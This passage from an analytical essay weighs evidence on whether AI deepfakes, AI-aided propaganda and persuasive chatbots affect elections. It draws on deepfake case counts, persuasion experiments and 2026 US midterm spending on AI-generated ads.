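Daepp and colleagues' explanation and Kapoor and Narayanan's lead to different predictions if the restraints weaken, for example if courts strike down laws against political deepfakes or voters stop minding when a candidate uses one. If Daepp and colleagues are right, parties and well-known influencers will then make many more deepfakes even if the technology stays the same. The advertisements in the 2026 US midterms help to test this. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the number may rise but few voters will change their minds, because the fakes will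 still appeal mainly to people who agree with them. Kapoor and Narayanan would have more reason to worry about deeper polarisation or a further decline of journalism, which would increase demand for crude fakes as well as deepfakes. Both predictions could come true, because Daepp and colleagues' is about who makes deepfakes rather than what effect they have on voters.

Even if the restraints hold, Daepp and colleagues expect persuasive content openly made with AI, and posts varied by machine, to become more common, because the people behind them currently risk much less.

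### A century of alarms

Kapoor and Narayanan also support their scepticism with a history of similar fears. In 1912, when photo retouching was fairly new, US legislators considered a bill that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable versions of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because of their supposed potential to generate misinformation. Commentators then worried about deepfakes in the 2020 US election, LLaMA in 2023, and AI image editors on smartphones in 2024. Simon and Altay add radio and Photoshop to the list, and call the pattern the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", a term from the psychologist Amy Orben.

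Past false alarms are a good reason to doubt a new warning only if it resembles them. Most were warnings that fakes would become easier to make or harder to spot. Both have happened repeatedly without any clear effect on an election, so another such warning deserves little weight. A warning that machines will argue with voters one at a time is different, and we can learn little about it from the history of photo retouching.

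Kapoor and Narayanan's list also leaves out fears that proved justified. Daepp and colleagues mention radio too, but they say its introduction, like that of social media, had serious consequences for marginalised people.

People may also prevent a predicted harm by acting on the alarm, as Simon and Altay acknowledge. Daepp and colleagues interviewed Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the founder of an Indian AI company, who had acted on it. After a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry and the prime minister called for a ban, Jadoun stopped making deepfakes and thought his business was over. He and other technologists published a pledge to be open about their use of AI, and he began putting a visible watermark on his work. If many creators reacted this way, the alarm was one reason Kapoor and Narayanan later found so few deepfakes.

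### Institutions and journalism instead of curbs on AI

Kapoor and Narayanan think blaming AI is appealing because it makes the problem look easy to solve. They put more weight on polarisation, which has increased distrust of the media, and on the drastic fall in journalism's revenue over two decades as audiences and advertisers moved online. Citing the historian Sam Lebovic, they conclude that better information depends on strengthening democracy and its institutions, a larger task that no technical fix or targeted regulation can replace.

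This is the least developed part of their essay. They write that looking at demand is a much more effective way to identify remedies, but they don't describe any measure that has reduced demand. If people prefer sources that confirm their views, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, better-funded newspapers may not reach the readers who most need them. Simon and Altay cite some research in which access to good news coverage made people more resistant to misinformation. They also warn that sweeping laws against AI content could restrict legitimate speech, and that a focus on AI distracts from older threats such as purges of voter rolls and the intimidation of election officials.

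If Daepp and colleagues are right, however, legal curbs did some good, because creators who feared prosecution held back. The researchers recommend further restraints, such as having AI tools verify their users and marking accounts that have spread deceptive material.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out a broader view of misuse in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that developers cannot make a model safe just by training it to refuse harmful requests, because the harm often depends on what the user does with the output. A marketer and a fraudster, for example, may ask for the same persuasive email. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, where people try to use its output to do harm. These include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training against fraudulent email. To counter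 influence operations, they suggest using AI to help moderators identify coordinated activity.

Kapoor and Narayanan also list the "pollution of the information ecosystem" and the decline of the free press among the risks that AI may amplify. They propose that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism. Here they give AI a larger role in the problem than the title of their deepfake essay suggests.

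In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explained that their view of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares for it. It doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly, since an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. By that standard, the machine-varied posts that Daepp and colleagues describe may be a more serious problem than deepfakes, because they help propagandists evade the detection that downstream defences rely on.

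## Where critics disagree with the essay, and the evidence on each point

### Whether 78 known cases are enough

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), three researchers at New York University, had warned against the panic over AI before the 2024 elections, but they think Kapoor and Narayanan went too far in dismissing those fears. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, they call it "impetuous" to claim that political misinformation is not an AI problem. They think there is too little data to support a firm conclusion either way.

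They had tried to collect the data themselves by setting up an archive with the American Association of Political Consultants and asking consultants and the public for examples. The consultants sent very few, perhaps because voters dislike the technology and nobody wanted to admit to using it. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's political ad libraries by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created". Both companies label such ads but leave the label out of the data that researchers can download, so nobody can filter for it. The archive ended up with 71 examples. Many were already famous, but some came from smaller races, including deceptively altered images from a candidate for governor and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model.

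The archive's contents are consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's main finding. Brennen and colleagues saw no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the US general election, but they object to basing so much on only 78 cases. They note that a team at Purdue University found just under 500 cases, going back to 2017, by including posts from ordinary users. They consider even that list far from representative.

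A commenter on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog, who claimed to be a WIRED contributor, objected that the magazine could list only known AI content, and that people make AI content every day without anyone recognising it.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that another team, at the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank, had found only 133 cases. GMF's *Spitting Images* covers elections from September 2023 onwards, and its entries relate to over a third of the elections held since then. If thousands of serious fakes had been circulating, one might expect a second team to have found far more.

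That is reassuring only if the two teams looked in different places. GMF works from open sources and updates its list as the media report new cases, so a fake that no journalist noticed is likely to be missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can be applied to the fakes. Suppose that 60 fakes appeared on both lists (an invented figure). The standard estimate of the total would be 78 × 133 ÷ 60, or about 173. This assumes that a fake on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, so if both teams rely on news coverage, the true total is higher than the estimate.

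The missing cases are probably also more often deceptive than the known ones, because a campaign that openly uses an AI avatar wants people to notice it and a forger does not. The real share of deceptive uses is therefore probably above half. But a fake big enough to swing a national election would be hard to miss, because the victim would want to expose it. The lists are therefore better evidence against one decisive deepfake than against many small ones in local races or private chats. The study of viral WhatsApp messages in India that Simon and Altay cite avoids part of this problem because the researchers examined the messages themselves, though they too could count only the fakes they recognised.

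A longer list of deepfakes would not show how many votes the fake clips in Slovakia changed, and Slovakia is the case that worried Farid most. The country voted on 30 September 2023, before the elections that WIRED set out to track, although Kapoor and Narayanan's spreadsheet does include a cost estimate for the vote-rigging recording. GMF began its list a month before the vote and describes more than one fake clip, including one in which the liberal leader seemed to discuss raising the price of beer. The people tracking deepfakes know about these clips because journalists reported them so widely.

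Brennen and colleagues propose that platforms add a field to their downloadable ad data to show whether an ad used AI. This would help with paid advertising, but not with ordinary posts or private messages.

### Whether intent to deceive is the right measure

Daniel Schiff, who helped build the Purdue list, thinks some deepfakes did harm without fooling anyone. He told PolitiFact that they had "seemingly quite effectively" stirred up partisan hostility. Most of the fakes on the Purdue list were satire, and the next largest group was meant to damage reputations. They showed Harris as a communist or a clown, and Trump as a fascist or a criminal. After Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, falsely claimed that Haitians in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, AI images of animal abuse spread widely online. Such images can keep a false story going even among people who know they're fake.

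Farid had worried less about a single devastating fake than about this kind of material, which he called "death by a thousand cuts", according to Michigan Public (2024).

Schiff's claim, which he qualified with "seemingly", was a judgement rather than a measurement. Trump and Vance had already spread the story about pets to a huge audience, and Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven it. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College and his co-authors found that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* treats weak, indirect effects on the quality of debate as conceivable, which seems about right on this evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan could also reply that hostile cartoons were already cheap to make before AI, but their count cannot show that the non-deceptive half did little harm.

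The count also leaves out the liar's dividend, in which politicians dismiss real material as AI-generated, because doing so doesn't involve making a deepfake. Trump falsely claimed that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. When CNN reported that Mark Robinson, then North Carolina's lieutenant governor, had posted offensive comments on a pornography forum, he blamed AI, an explanation one expert called "nearly impossible". Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that doubt about real material was a prominent concern in the midterms by September 2026.

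The intent behind a deepfake can be hard to judge even when the deepfake is public. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in the 2026 Senate race in Texas. In the ad, an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. The crayon suggests satire, but the monologue shows Talarico saying things he didn't say, which Kapoor and Narayanan give as an example of deception, and Talarico called it lying.

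Kapoor and Narayanan treat openly labelled campaign material as non-deceptive, but Brennen told NPR that research has found voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads (Jackson, 2026). A campaign can therefore disclose its use of AI and still mislead most of its viewers. Brennen nevertheless shares one of the essay's main conclusions. He thinks lawmakers worried about deceptive content should treat it the same way whether the maker used AI, Photoshop or an actor.

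Chatbots' mistakes are a clearer exception to the claim that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

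The argument that similar content can be made cheaply without AI doesn't apply to chatbot errors, because nobody set out to produce them. Voters have also asked for the answers and have little reason to doubt them. Chatbot errors make up only a handful of the 78 cases, but the fault behind a single case can affect every voter who asks the same question.

### Whether AI helps propagandists to reach and persuade people

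The covert campaigns that OpenAI described in May 2024 produced plenty of text but reached few readers. In October 2026 the company reported that Iranian operatives had placed almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets, though that number doesn't show how many people read or believed them. Established outlets already have readers, so placing stories in them gets around the distribution bottleneck. Propagandists planted stories in newspapers long before AI, but they need fluent copy that suits the publication to get past an editor, and AI makes that copy cheaper to produce. In this case, cheaper production also helps with distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan treat as a separate cost.

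The evidence on persuasion has changed more since the essay appeared. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 tested how well such conversations persuade people.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. A conversation changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much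 less. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right about conversation, but personal tailoring seems to matter less than they expected.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a problem for the view that AI adds little to misinformation, because a campaign that trained a chatbot only to persuade people might also make it say more false things.

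In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates. Before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier research had found for video ads. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

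These results contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that people on the other side are very hard to convince, at least when those people agree to talk. But someone can move a few points on a scale without changing their vote, and, as Simon and Altay point out, it is difficult to get voters to sit through such a conversation.

Suppose that a chatbot changes the votes of five in every 100 people who talk to it, but only one in 100 people invited to talk to it does so. It then changes one vote for every 2,000 people invited. An ad that almost everyone sees, and that changes the vote of one viewer in 1,000, would change almost twice as many votes.

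Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with real figures in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as actual campaign ads, a less dramatic result than Lin and colleagues'. They then estimated the full cost of changing one person's mind, including the cost of getting that person's attention, at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with conventional campaigning. However, conventional methods were much easier to use on a large scale.

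A saving of a quarter to a half is useful but not revolutionary, so on these figures Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on distribution holds up well for campaigns, but less well for the companies that run popular chatbots. When voters ask a chatbot they already use about politics, nobody has to pay to reach them, and the company decides how the chatbot answers.

### Whether the conclusion survives heavy use

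Few American campaigns used AI in their advertisements in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that election cycle and far more in 2026. The figures in the table come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

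| Date of report (2026) | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

Political campaigns spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

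These are minimum figures, because the Wesleyan Media Project can't always tell whether an ad used AI. Its researchers look for disclaimers, follow news reports and flag suspicious visuals. In May they had only just begun to check the ads themselves, so they relied more on disclaimers and news reports. Part of the apparent fall in disclosure may come from better detection of unlabelled ads. Even so, most of the ads in the October count had no disclaimer, when 30 states required some kind of disclaimer.

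The spending figures are weak evidence of deception because, as Rogelberg explains, they cover everything from a synthetic handshake in place of stock footage to an invented speech by an opponent. They also measure what advertisers paid to show the ads, which is much more than AI could have cost them. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that reaching people is the expensive part. In late May, AI ads accounted for only roughly 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races. The whole $137 million was about 37% more than the just over $100 million that the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports advertisers spent on Ohio's Senate race alone in two weeks.

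Paid advertising does weaken the essay's argument about demand, however. People choose which posts to look for and share, but a false claim in a television ad reaches viewers who weren't looking for it, including undecided ones.

The growth is also relevant to Daepp and colleagues' argument, in *Generative Propaganda*, that political actors had avoided deepfakes for fear of harming their reputations. AI video had improved a great deal since 2024, which explains some of the rise. But both parties could buy the same software, so better tools don't explain why Republicans made so many more of the ads. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI ads, partly because Trump and other party leaders have supported the industry. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group,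 told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force".

Voters generally still did not accept deepfakes. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Restraint seems to have weakened because some campaigns stopped expecting consequences for using deepfakes, which supports Daepp and colleagues' account of who makes them.

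The ads' effect on the vote is much less clear. NPR's headline was *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans, who had bought most of the ads, suffered heavy losses, and their strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won in Texas.

Those results show that AI ads don't reliably win elections, but the ads may still have had an effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, or they might have angered his supporters into voting. The party that bought most of the ads also had a bad year for other reasons, so comparing winners and losers can't isolate the effect of AI. A better test would randomly vary which voters saw the ads, as Allcott and colleagues did with political ads on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and compare each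 AI ad with a conventional one making the same claim.

Some of the ads may have been meant for sympathetic online influencers rather than undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, from the experience of one mayoral campaign, that candidates make AI videos mainly so that influencers who already like them will spread them. This could bring a candidate donations, followers and a national profile, even if the videos persuade no one to switch sides.
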